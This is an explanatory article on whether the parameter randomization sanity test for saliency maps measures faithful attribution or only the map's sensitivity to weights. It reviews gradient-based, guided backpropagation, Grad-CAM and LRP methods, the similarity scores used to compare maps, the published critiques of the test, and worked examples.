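# Does the parameter randomization test measure faithful attribution or changes in the randomized network?

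## How the parameter randomization test works

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a raw score, or logit, for each class. Training adjusts the network's weights until the right class usually gets the highest logit. A large network has millions of weights, and by reading them an engineer can learn almost nothing about why the network classified a photograph as one species of bird rather than another.

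Attribution methods offer a partial answer. An attribution method takes a network, an input image and a target class, and returns an attribution map, also known as a saliency map, which scores how much each pixel contributed to the logit for that class. The map often looks convincing when laid over the image as a heat map, but one that covers the bird will look convincing whether or not the network used the bird.

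*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to test saliency maps without judging them by eye. The test replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, computes the map again and measures how much it has changed. The paper argues that a map that hardly changes cannot depend on what the network learned, though critics dispute what an unchanged map shows.

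### The attribution methods

Let f be the function that takes an image x to the logit of the target class, and let xᵢ be the value of pixel i. The simplest map is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the logit changes as pixel i gets brighter. For a linear function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂). Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the pixel value, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, which in the linear case is exactly what each pixel adds to the output.

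Both maps go wrong where the function has flattened out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is the standard operation that turns negative numbers into zero. This function climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit for an output that it plainly raised. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from a reference input x′ (for images, usually a black picture) to the actual input:

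IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the input gets a score of 1, which equals the full rise in the output.

Guided backpropagation changes how the gradient is calculated. Ordinary backpropagation passes derivatives back from the output through the layers, and a derivative passes through a ReLU unit only if the unit was active. Guided backpropagation also sets negative derivatives to zero at each ReLU unit. The resulting map is usually much cleaner than a raw gradient, but it is no longer the derivative of f.

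Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. It computes a weighted sum of the feature maps Aᵏ of the last convolutional layer, which are grids of activations that each respond to some pattern in the image. The weight αₖ of each map is the average of ∂f/∂Aᵏ over all its positions. Grad-CAM keeps the positive part of the sum, ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ), and enlarges this small grid to the size of the image. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged map by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

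Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the logit and redistributes it backward, layer by layer, as "relevance". In the basic rule, each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so that Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ, where a stands for activations and w for weights. LRP also includes variants of this rule. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator to keep it away from zero. The αβ-rule, as described in *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), treats positive and negative contributions separately and scales them by α and β, with α − β = 1 to conserve total relevance. The choice of rule matters a good deal for the test. On a ReLU network without bias terms, applying the ε-rule at every layer gives the same map as gradient × input, a known result that Sarpong and Commey (2026) restate in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The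 αβ-rule has no such equivalence.

### Randomizing the network

The experimenter first computes the trained network's map for a given image. They then replace some or all of the weights with random values and compute the map again for the same image and target class. In cascading randomization, Adebayo and colleagues randomized the output layer first, then each layer below it in turn, keeping every earlier replacement, until the whole network was random. In the layer-by-layer version, they randomized a single layer and left the others as trained, to find out which layers a map depends on. An online catalogue of evaluation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, also lists a cascade that runs from the input layer up.

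The main network in the 2018 experiments was Inception v3, a large convolutional network that classified ImageNet photographs. The correct class was among its top five predictions 93.9% of the time. The experimenters divided the network into 17 blocks for the cascade and re-initialized the filter weights, biases and batch normalization variables in each block. They also used two small networks, a convolutional one and a multi-layer perceptron (a plain stack of fully connected layers), on the handwritten digits of MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. On MNIST, the convolutional network reached a test accuracy of 99.2% and the perceptron 98.7%. Another network, Inception v4, estimated children's ages from hand X-rays.

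Randomizing the weights requires choosing how large the new ones should be. Adebayo and colleagues drew theirs from a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with its tails cut off, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, and obtained the same results with a uniform distribution. Most deep learning software instead scales the weights to the width of the layer. Xavier initialization uses a variance of 2/(n_in + n_out) and He initialization uses 2/n_in, where n_in and n_out are the numbers of inputs to and outputs from the layer.

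These schemes produce signals of very different sizes. If a layer's weights have variance σ² and its n inputs come from ReLU units, the layer multiplies the mean square of the signal by about nσ²/2. Under He initialization that factor is 1, so the signal keeps its size. Under Xavier initialization with layers of equal width it is ½, so ten layers shrink a typical activation to about a thirtieth of its original size. With a fixed standard deviation of 0.01, the factor depends on the width. In the 2018 perceptron, which has hidden layers of 2,500 and 1,500 units, the second hidden layer would cut the signal to roughly a third, and the output layer would cut what remains to a quarter. Two experimenters who both report "random weights" may therefore have tested networks with very different outputs.

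### Scoring the similarity of two maps

Adebayo and colleagues rescaled every map to the range from −1 to 1, which removes its magnitude. They then compared the maps using four similarity scores.

Spearman rank correlation ranks the pixels of each map by score and correlates the two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings are the same, 0 means they are uncorrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Adebayo and colleagues computed it twice, on the signed scores and on their absolute values. If randomization only flipped the sign of every score, the signed correlation would be −1 but the absolute one would be 1.

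The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from image processing and compares maps A and B patch by patch. For each patch it multiplies a term for the average level by a term for the pattern:

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ is the mean of a patch, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the range of values. Identical patches score 1, and patches that do not vary together score close to 0. The fourth score correlates histograms of gradients (HOG), which record the strength of edges in each direction within each small cell of the map. The last two scores suit natural images, so the 2018 study reported them only for ImageNet.

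To calibrate the scores, the same authors compared gradient maps for 50 ImageNet pictures with pure Gaussian noise, and all four scores came out within 0.002 of zero. This baseline is rather easy to exceed, because two maps of the same picture can share its outlines even if the networks that produced them have nothing in common.

In recent work, the result of the test still depends on which similarity score is used. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports the test for a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) on 28 maps per method. After complete randomization, the network's built-in maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the originals, and by that score alone they would seem almost unchanged. But their rank correlation was −0.163, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 0.109, where chance gives about 0.10. Cosine similarity is a poor guide for smooth maps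 with mostly similar values because such maps, treated as vectors, point in nearly the same direction however their patches are ranked.

### The 2018 results by method

Adebayo and colleagues reported that the gradient map changed substantially under randomization, and they counted gradients and Grad-CAM as passing. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same on every network and dataset, however much of the network was random. For the X-ray network, the guided backpropagation maps of the trained network and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable by eye. Adebayo and colleagues compared these maps to the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained model.

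The paper's verdict that Grad-CAM passes is less secure than the summary suggests. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM was among the highest, along with those of the two methods that failed. A map that starts out smooth and coarse may keep a high SSIM for that reason alone, but the verdict evidently does not rest on SSIM.

Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. The shape of the bird remained visible in the maps after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, and the absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG scores reflected this similarity. But the pattern of positive and negative scores was lost, and the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues' 2018 paper did not classify either method as passing or failing, but some later summaries do. Sarpong and Commey, for example, list integrated gradients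 as passing and cite the 2018 paper.

The analysis came to include the signs of attributions partly because of an objection to an earlier workshop paper by members of the same group. That paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had found that the maps of random and trained networks were similar for several methods, including integrated gradients. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note About* that its rank correlations used absolute values. They repeated the MNIST experiment on 50 images. The correlation for integrated gradients stayed high throughout the cascade with absolute values but dropped to zero when signs were kept.

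They also found why the absolute rank correlation was so high. The formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so with a black reference image, every black pixel scores exactly zero for any network. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and these shared zeros push the correlation towards 1. When Sundararajan and Taly left those pixels out, the correlation fell sharply once the output layer was randomized, then settled around 0.4. The remaining correlation also comes from the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Multiplying one image by two unrelated random vectors gives maps with an average absolute rank correlation of 0.424, so two unrelated networks would also score about 0.4.

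Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) later produced the fullest early results for LRP. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, they ran the cascade with several LRP variants and scored the maps by SSIM. The maps from LRP and guided backpropagation changed less than those from the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, so both methods did worse on the test.

### Parameter sensitivity and faithfulness

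Let E(f, x) be the map that method E gives for network f at input x, and let f_R be the randomized network. The test computes the similarity between E(f, x) and E(f_R, x) as a measure of parameter sensitivity, which is how much a method's map changes when the weights change.

A map is faithful to the extent that it agrees with the behaviour of the network it was computed for, so E(f, x) is compared with f, and E(f_R, x) with f_R. Measuring this requires running the network, for instance by hiding the highest-scoring pixels and recording how far the logit drops. The randomization test does not examine the outputs of either network.

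For a linear model f(x) = w · x and its randomized version f_R(x) = v · x, with v random, the gradient method returns w and v respectively, and both maps are exactly right. A hypothetical method that returns v for f and w for f_R would be wrong both times, but it would get the same similarity score as the gradient, because all four scores stay the same when the two maps are swapped. A low similarity score therefore does not establish that either map is faithful. Inferring from a high score that a map is unfaithful requires a further premise about how much the behaviour of f_R differs from that of f.

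The early papers did not separate faithfulness from sensitivity to parameters. The workshop paper described re-initialization as a way to assess explanations "for faithfulness". *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* referred more often to sensitivity to parameters, but it also concluded that methods that fail the test cannot support tasks that require explanations faithful to the model.

Completeness is one of two formal properties that relate an attribution map to the network it explains, and both properties apply to the randomized network f_R as well as to f. It requires the scores to add up to the network's output at the input minus its output at the reference input: Σᵢ Eᵢ(f, x) = f(x) − f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues proved that integrated gradients satisfies completeness, so when the method is applied to f_R, its scores must sum to f_R(x) − f_R(x′). Completeness constrains only the total,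 so a map can satisfy it and still assign credit to the wrong pixels.

An attribution method has the null-player property if Eᵢ(f, x) = 0 whenever the network does not respond to feature i. The name comes from game theory, where a null player adds nothing to any coalition. Sundararajan and colleagues call the property Sensitivity(b), or dummy. The gradient has this property but not completeness, and integrated gradients have both. LRP conserves the logit from layer to layer, except for what biases and stabilizing constants absorb, but Sarpong and Commey note that some of its rules can give an irrelevant feature a nonzero score. Guided backpropagation guarantees neither completeness nor the null-player property.

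Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) report the two kinds of evidence separately in their paper on *GNN-VIEW*, a tool for inspecting weather and ocean forecasting networks. One appendix covers the completeness of their integrated gradients, and another covers the 2018 sanity checks.

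## Two readings of an unchanged map

Guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map for a trained network and one with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues considered this a failure of the method because a map that does not depend on the weights cannot depend on what the network learned. Their critics reply that nobody can call it a failure before checking how the random network processes the image.

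### The case for the test

Adebayo and colleagues base their argument on invariances. An attribution method is invariant to a change in the network or its training data if the method's maps stay the same after the change. Every method has invariances, and many are harmless. For example, adding a constant to the logit does not change the gradient. But a user who finds an invariance that conflicts with their task can reject the method for that task.

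The 2018 paper discusses debugging more than any other task. Everything a network has learned, including its mistakes, is stored in its weights. Suppose a network for reading X-rays relies on a marker that one hospital puts in the corner of its films. An engineer can discover this fault from a map only if the map would have looked different without it. If a method returns the same map even when random numbers replace all the weights, it is hard to see how it could detect the much smaller difference between a faulty network and a sound one.

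Let H be the hypothesis that the network has learned to use the corner marker, and let m be the map. By Bayes' rule, seeing m multiplies the odds on H by P(m | H) / P(m | not H). If the method returns m whatever the weights are, both probabilities equal 1, so seeing m doesn't change the engineer's odds, even if m happens to cover exactly the pixels that the network uses.

Adebayo and colleagues make a parallel argument about training data in the same paper. They trained networks on images with shuffled labels and compared the resulting maps with those of normally trained networks. They point out that a map for CT scans could not explain anything about how scans relate to diagnoses if it stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses.

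An edge detector does not use the network at all, so randomizing the network's parameters cannot change its output. Yet Adebayo and colleagues showed that, for three ImageNet pictures, this output looks strikingly like some saliency maps. Guided backpropagation and its variants were the closest to it by SSIM. Because the edges of a bird lie on the bird, a viewer who expects the network to use the bird will take an edge map as confirmation. A convincing picture is therefore no evidence that a map depends on the network. A map that resembles edges may still be right, though, because a network may well respond to edges.

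The paper's analysis of a very small network supports that reservation. The network slides one 3 × 3 filter over a grey image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Its gradient at a pixel is Σ aₖwₖ, summed over the nine filter positions that cover the pixel, where wₖ is a filter weight and aₖ is 1 if the unit at that position is active and 0 otherwise. Inside a uniform patch every unit computes the same value, so all of them are active or none are, and the gradient is constant. Near an edge only some units are active, and the gradient takes other values. The map therefore tends to show edges even when the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the convolutional structure produces the edge-like look. But the map is also the exact derivative of the network, so a faithful map of an untrained network can resemble the output of an edge detector.

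In their earlier workshop paper, Adebayo and colleagues suggested that the maps were similar because of the network's architecture. A convolutional network keeps the layout of a picture even with random weights, and its random features can be useful. They cited Alain and Bengio's finding that the features of a random three-layer convolutional network are enough to classify MNIST digits with 2% error. They wrote the network as f(g(x; γ); θ), with g for the lower layers and f for the upper ones, and conjectured that the maps depend mainly on g. The critics later used the same division for the opposite purpose, arguing that if the lower layers limit what the whole network can respond to, a faithful map ought to reflect that.

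The full 2018 paper grants that a map may carry information about the architecture alone, but argues that people should then use the method only where knowing the architecture is enough. Knowing the architecture is seldom enough to explain why a network misread an X-ray.

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) tries to measure how much of the saliency in networks that plan vehicle routes comes from the architecture. The experimenters perturbed the stop with the highest attribution score and counted how often the network's decision flipped, with trained weights and with random ones. Decisions flipped more often with trained weights in every case, but for one encoder they flipped only about 1.7 times as often, against 3.5 times or more for others. The paper concludes that part of that encoder's saliency is "architectural rather than learned". But a random network whose decision flips has still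 responded to the perturbed stop. The ratio shows how much training added to that response, and is no evidence that the random network's scores were wrong.

Adebayo and colleagues offered their tests as sanity checks to perform before using a method, not as a measure of quality. They hoped the paper would be a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". An invariance can rule out a method for certain tasks, but they do not argue that a method is suitable just because it responds to the weights.

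Later summaries make stronger claims. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) classifies the test under fidelity and calls an explanation that persists after randomization "likely generic". Sarpong and Commey write that an attribution that does not change substantially "is not explaining the model", though they add that passing the check is not sufficient to show that it is.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the most general version of this argument. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent brain activity, because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons they made. The paper argues that a plausible explanation of a random network is a similar false positive, and that researchers should use random networks as a null hypothesis. They would run the same analysis on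 the trained network and on several randomized copies, and believe the finding only if the trained network stands out. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. Fully randomized networks are one possible null. Researchers can answer different questions with others, such as a network with a single re-initialized block or a partly trained network.

How well the salmon comparison fits depends on the claim being tested. The paper uses the term only for explanations found in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its own demonstration meets that condition, because the experimenters used 300 sentences from film reviews to look for sentiment in a random copy of BERT, a language model, and a random model has certainly not learned sentiment. Attribution maps involve a weaker claim, that a particular pixel raised a particular logit by a certain amount. Pixels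 raise and lower logits in a random network too. Unlike the salmon, which had no response to the photographs, a random network can respond to its input, and a map of that response can be right or wrong.

### The missing premise

The critics' objection starts from the fact that the test changes the weights, while faithfulness concerns the function the network computes. Weights can change without changing that function. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's bias and all its incoming weights, then halving its outgoing weights, leaves the function the same. Sarpong and Commey list it as an axiom that functionally equivalent models should receive identical attributions. This property is called implementation invariance, and the gradient and integrated gradients both have it, so they must return the same map after the doubling and halving. A method whose map changed would depend on something other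 than the network's behaviour.

Random re-initialization is a much more drastic change. But to conclude from an unchanged map that a method is unfaithful, we still have to assume that the random network differs from the trained one in the behavior the map is supposed to record. Lower accuracy does not guarantee this. The workshop paper reports the accuracy of Inception v3 beside each block it randomized, starting from 97% on 1,000 test images. Accuracy can fall to chance, though, because all the logits have shrunk or because the network now always predicts the same class, and we can't infer from either which pixels the target logit depends on.

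The triangle inequality shows how much hangs on the premise. Suppose that each network has a correct map for the image, under some agreed definition of a pixel's contribution. Let D be the distance between the two correct maps and δ the distance between the two maps that the method returned, and let e and e_R be the errors of the returned maps for the trained and the random network. Then D ≤ e + δ + e_R, which gives

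e + e_R ≥ D − δ.

If the correct maps are far apart and the returned maps are close together, at least one returned map must be wrong. If the correct maps are also close together, D − δ is near zero or negative, and an unchanged map is not evidence of error. By the same reasoning, e + e_R ≥ δ − D, so a method whose maps change more than the correct ones do is also in error. The randomization test measures δ but not D.

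The inequality also doesn't show which of the two maps is wrong. A method could be exactly right about the trained network and wrong only about the random one, which nobody intends to use. Defenders of the test fairly respond that if the method would have returned the same map for a network that works quite differently, it was right about the trained one by luck.

Binder and colleagues raised the objection in 2022, writing that randomization-based checks "may always reward explanations that change under randomization", even when the network's output hardly changes. That is, a method does well if δ is large, whatever D is. They also gave reasons, one backed by a theorem, why a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are randomized.

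They doubted the test because it conflicted with other evidence. When they blurred the highest-scoring regions of an image and measured how far the network's prediction fell, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. This is nearly the reverse of the randomization test's ranking. Because the occlusion result concerns only the trained network, it is evidence that e is small for these methods but not evidence about the size of e_R.

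*qZACH-ViT* resolves a similar conflict the other way. Two of its methods had done well in perturbation tests, but their maps before and after full randomization had a cosine similarity close to 1, so the paper treats their perturbation results with caution. One of them, RISE, repeatedly hides random parts of the image, runs the network on each masked copy and averages the masks, weighted by the network's scores. Because a RISE map is computed only from the masks and these scores, the method does use the network, even when the map barely changes. The map probably barely changes because the scores vary little from mask to mask, which would make the average almost flat for both the trained and the randomized network. The paper's other measures fit this explanation, since the ranking of patches did deteriorate.

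Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute the problem to the images used in the test. An MNIST image contains one digit on a black background. If a random network represents the image well, they argue, its map could reasonably highlight the digit. The trained network's map should highlight it too, because the image contains nothing else. Agreement between the two maps is then no evidence against the method. They suspect a similar effect in ImageNet, where the object is often alone in the centre. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network has learned and which images the experimenter uses to compare the maps. When they built tasks with several objects in each image, guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks.

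How far the MNIST argument applies depends on what the scores measure. If they measure contributions relative to a black picture, black pixels score zero for any network, as they did with integrated gradients, so any faithful map will be confined to the digit. Inside the digit the map may still vary, because the same stroke may raise the class logit in one network and lower it in another. But brightening a black corner of the image may well change the logit of a random perceptron, so a correct raw gradient map for that network would extend over the background too. Like raw gradients, guided backpropagation does not multiply by pixel values, so the digit in its maps needs another explanation. Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Nie and colleagues suggesting that the method partly reconstructs the input.

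### A four-feature example

The premise can fail in a function small enough to check by hand. Let f(x) = a₁(x₁ + x₂) + a₂x₃, with a fourth feature x₄ that has no effect, and take the input x = (2, 1, 1, 5). Gradient × input gives the map (2a₁, a₁, a₂, 0). In the table, the trained weights are (a₁, a₂) = (3, 1), and the map from each of three replacements is compared with the trained map by Spearman rank correlation.

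| Weights (a₁, a₂) | Output f(x) | Map | Correlation, signed | Correlation, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), trained | 10 | (6, 3, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| (0.03, 0.01) | 0.1 | (0.06, 0.03, 0.01, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| (−2, 1) | −5 | (−4, −2, 1, 0) | −0.8 | 1.0 |
| (1, 4) | 7 | (2, 1, 4, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

All four maps are exact. The function is linear, so each score equals what its feature adds to the output. The scores sum to f(x), and x₄ gets zero although it has the largest value.

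The weights (0.03, 0.01) reduce the output to a hundredth of its trained value. If an experimenter rescales each map so that its largest score is 1, the new map is identical to the trained one, and gradient × input would count as completely insensitive under the test. But the new function weights the features in the same proportions as the old one. The two differ only in scale, which the rescaling removed.

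With weights (−2, 1), the first two features now lower the output, a drastic change in behaviour. The map's signs correctly show this change, so the signed correlation detects it, but a comparison of absolute values does not. Ranked from largest score to smallest, features 1 to 4 have ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 in the trained map and 4, 3, 1, 2 in the new one. The squared differences add up to 18, so the signed correlation is 1 − 6 × 18/(4 × 15) = −0.8. With weights (1, 4), x₃ becomes the most important feature, and both the signed and absolute correlations fall to 0.4.

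The example proves that similar maps do not imply an unfaithful map unless one also knows something about the two functions, but it does not show that any particular method is faithful. A method that returned the input, (2, 1, 1, 5), for every function would score 1.0 in every comparison, as an edge detector would. It would also be wrong each time, because it gives the largest attribution to a feature that has no effect. A method that always returned (6, 3, 1, 0) would score 1.0 as well. It would be correct for the trained weights, correct up to scale for (0.03, 0.01), and wrong for the other two pairs. If (0.03, 0.01) were the only replacement, the similarity score could not distinguish gradient × input from either of these methods.

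Repeating the randomization helps if we know what score to expect from a faithful method. If a₁ and a₂ are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0, a₁ will be larger than a₂ in absolute value half the time, and the absolute ranking of the features will then match the trained one exactly. Over all draws, the absolute rank correlation for gradient × input averages about 0.78, even though every map is exact. The signed rank correlation averages 0, because reversing the signs of both weights reverses the ranking. The two impostors average 1.0 on either score. An average of 1.0 over many draws would therefore be strong evidence against a method here, while an average of 0.78 on absolute values would not count against it.

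### A yes-or-no finding

Binder and colleagues take a position between the two readings. They accept that changing the weights should change the network's behaviour and therefore the explanation, and they say that their results do not contradict this part of the 2018 paper. But they argue that the similarity score should "only be used as a binary test" of whether randomization affects the map, not to choose between two methods that both pass. More dissimilarity is not necessarily better, since maps of pure noise would score among the best. The version published in 2023 is also milder in tone than the preprint. In the preprint's abstract, they complained that people regard the test as a "sole criterion", while in the published abstract they warn against using it as a "primary criterion".

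The other critics also don't defend methods that ignore the network. Sundararajan and Taly wrote in 2018 that they had not shown attribution methods to be trustworthy, only that the workshop paper had not shown the contrary. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should debug a network with a method that is independent of it, but they worry that this requirement may be too weak to tell existing methods apart. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two modified versions of the test and keeps sensitivity to parameters as the basic criterion. The disagreement is over whether a similarity score can identify a method that ignores the network.

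When the test is read as a yes-or-no check on whether a method depends on the weights, a changed map is stronger evidence than an unchanged one. If a deterministic method returns a different map after randomization, it depends on the weights, and one clear example is enough to show this. Methods such as SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image, vary a little from run to run, so the change has to exceed that variation. An unchanged map shows only that these particular replacement weights had no visible effect, and the cause may be the method, the network or the score.

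Researchers still use the test in both ways. *Playing the Network Backward* reports that gradient maps respond strongly to randomization but adds that "this does not imply that they are faithful". Citing Binder and colleagues, it leaves out SSIM because input structure survives randomization and keeps the score deceptively high. It keeps absolute rank correlation and HOG, although surviving structure can raise those scores too.

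*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses the test as a graded measure. It re-initializes ten randomly selected layers and measures dependence on learned parameters as one minus the absolute correlation between the maps before and after, using a single batch of 32 pet photographs. This formula would treat a map as unchanged even if every score changed sign. Ten layers are also a larger share of a small network than of a big one, so the damage probably varies with network size, the variable the study set out to compare.

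*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) takes a middle position. It acknowledges the criticism by Binder and colleagues and calls the test a complementary diagnostic. After the last three layers of VGG16, an older image classifier, were randomized, the maps from SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. The maps from two other new methods changed more than those from all the baselines. The paper counts this as evidence that these two methods depend on the network's "actual decision process", but a large change is not evidence of that, for the reasons given above.

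The SplitLRP result is more troubling, for a reason that does not depend on how random networks behave. According to the paper, the method's rule makes the map largely insensitive to changes in the final weights. In VGG16, the logits for two classes differ only in the weights of the last layer, so a map that hardly depends on the last three layers should hardly depend on the target class. Anyone can check on the trained network whether two logits rely on the same pixels.

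Proofs or experiments could settle most of the remaining disagreement. One open question is how much of a network's behaviour survives when its upper layers are randomized and its lower layers keep their trained weights. Another is what a fully randomized network computes from an image, and whether its output varies enough for a map to describe. A third is whether the similarity score hides real changes in the map through rescaling or absolute values. Finally, for each method that failed the test, someone has to check whether the unchanged map fits the randomized network. Defenders of the test expect that it will not, at least for guided backpropagation, while critics have shown only that it could.

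## What survives when the upper layers are randomized

Until the last step of cascading randomization, the network keeps some trained layers next to the input. Binder and colleagues gave three reasons why a faithful map of such a network should stay partly the same. Some pixels have little effect on the trained layers, some connections bypass the random weights, and units with large activations tend to dominate a random sum. They gave these reasons to explain why the test's ranking of methods conflicted with their occlusion results.

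Some users of the test still expect the maps to bear no resemblance to the originals. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tests a method for explaining distances between embeddings, the vectors in which a network encodes its inputs. Its list of desirable behaviours includes maps that "change completely" when the experimenter randomizes layers.

### Pixels that the trained layers ignore

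The network computes f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower part, which keeps its trained weights, and g is the upper part, which the test randomizes. (The 2018 workshop paper used g for the lower part.) If changing pixel xᵢ leaves φ(x) the same, it also leaves the output the same, whether g is trained or random. A method with the null-player property must therefore give that pixel a score of zero both before and after randomization, and these shared zeros make the two maps more alike.

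The four-feature function in the previous section has this form, with φ(x) as the pair (x₁ + x₂, x₃) and g as the sum of these after multiplying them by a₁ and a₂. Feature x₄ never reaches g, so its score is zero for all weights. The lower part also fixes the ratio between the scores of x₁ and x₂, because g receives only their sum. Because of these two constraints, the absolute rank correlation averaged 0.78 over random weights.

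Pixels that scored zero in both maps inflated the absolute rank correlation for integrated gradients on MNIST. If a share p of the pixels scores zero in both maps and the absolute scores of the other pixels are unrelated, the expected rank correlation for a large map is 3p/(3p + (1 − p)²), which is 0.27 for p = 0.1, 0.48 for p = 0.2 and 0.86 for p = 0.5. The last figure is consistent with a simulation by Sundararajan and Taly, in which two random positive vectors with zeros in the same half of their entries had a rank correlation above 0.8. If the scores keep their signs, and positive and negative scores are equally common, the shared zeros fall in the middle of both rankings and do not raise the correlation on average.

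Nearly every pixel of a photograph has some effect on a trained convolutional layer, so the argument also has to cover weak responses. Binder and colleagues go from "unresponsive" to a "small" score without a calculation, but the calculation is easy for the gradient. Let Jᵢ be the vector of derivatives of φ's outputs with respect to pixel i, and let v be the vector of derivatives of g with respect to those outputs. By the chain rule, the gradient at pixel i is v · Jᵢ. If g is a single random layer, the entries of v are independent normal numbers with mean 0 and some standard deviation s. The gradient is then also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation s‖Jᵢ‖, and its absolute value averages about 0.8 s‖Jᵢ‖. The trained layers determine the score's typical size, and the random weights determine its sign. With several random layers, v is no longer exactly normal, but a pixel that barely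 affects φ will still tend to get a low score.

Binder and colleagues illustrated the argument on VGG-16. They kept the trained weights from the input up to layer 12, randomized everything above it with five different seeds, and computed LRP maps of the correct class for three photographs, labelled tench (a fish), golf ball and church. Much of the maps' layout survived under every seed. The outline of the fish, the fingers, the face and hat, the flagstick, the ball and the hole stood out before and after randomization, as evidence either for or against the class. The lake, the grass and the skin stayed irrelevant. Binder and colleagues report that the similarity scores stay well above zero, especially on absolute values, but they give no figures for these images.

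To check that φ was responsible, they also computed LRP maps for the sum of the activations at layer 12, without any layers above it. The lake, the grass and other uniform surfaces already had low relevance there. This check is not fully independent, because LRP is one of the methods whose behaviour is in dispute. A method that favoured edges regardless of the weights would also have given the lake a low score at layer 12. A more direct check would be to alter pixels of the lake and measure how much φ(x) changes, which requires no attribution method.

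The workshop paper that started the dispute provides better evidence. Adebayo and colleagues ran the cascade on Inception v3 for 200 ImageNet photographs and compared the maps by rank correlation of absolute scores. For the gradient, the correlation fell at first, then held steady while they randomized the middle blocks. As they approached the lower layers, the gradient maps changed more than those of any other method. The gradient is the exact derivative of whichever network it is computed for, so the steady stretch must be a property of the networks, although Adebayo and colleagues considered it a sign that the maps were insensitive to the weights. Roughly the same pixels had large derivatives while the lower layers were intact, as the calculation with Jᵢ predicts. Derivatives describe only very small changes to a pixel, though, so the result may not carry over to larger ones.

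The preserved-irrelevance argument covers only the pixels to which φ responds weakly. Where φ responds strongly, the trained and random networks may well differ. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the lower layers respond to both animals, but the trained upper layers may use only the dog's features to compute the logit for "dog". Random upper layers have not been trained to favor those features, so a faithful map of the random network should spread to the cat. The argument would not justify a map that stayed on the dog.

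The constraint also weakens as the cascade goes on, because φ loses a layer at each step and the first few layers of a convolutional network detect edges and colours almost everywhere in the image.

### Connections that bypass the random weights

In a residual network (ResNet), each block computes x + F(x), where x is the block's input and F is the function computed by its layers, which contain the block's weights. Randomizing these weights does not change the skip connection, which carries x forward unchanged.

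Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of ResNet-34 at a time, using the second convolution in the third block of each of the network's four stages. They plotted all 1,000 class logits before and after each randomization for the same three photographs. They report a significant correlation between the two sets of logits, but give no coefficient, and conclude that the network remains largely unchanged.

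They also compared the maps for one of these layers, which the software names "layer4.2.conv2". LRP can trace relevance separately through the block's skip connection and its weighted layers. When they randomized the layer, the relevance that passed through the skip connection hardly changed. The relevance that passed through the weighted layers changed a lot, but it was the weaker of the two, so the complete map looked much as before.

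The general argument starts from a linear approximation of the layers above the skip connection. The network then splits into two terms:

f̂(x; θ_R) = A(x; θ_R) + B(x)

Here θ_R stands for the randomized weights, A for everything that passes through them, and B for everything that goes around them. Suppose the attribution method is linear, meaning the map of a sum of two functions is the sum of their maps. The map of f̂ is then the map of A plus the map of B, and randomization doesn't change the map of B. A method could lose the map of B only by adding noise or leaving out part of the function.

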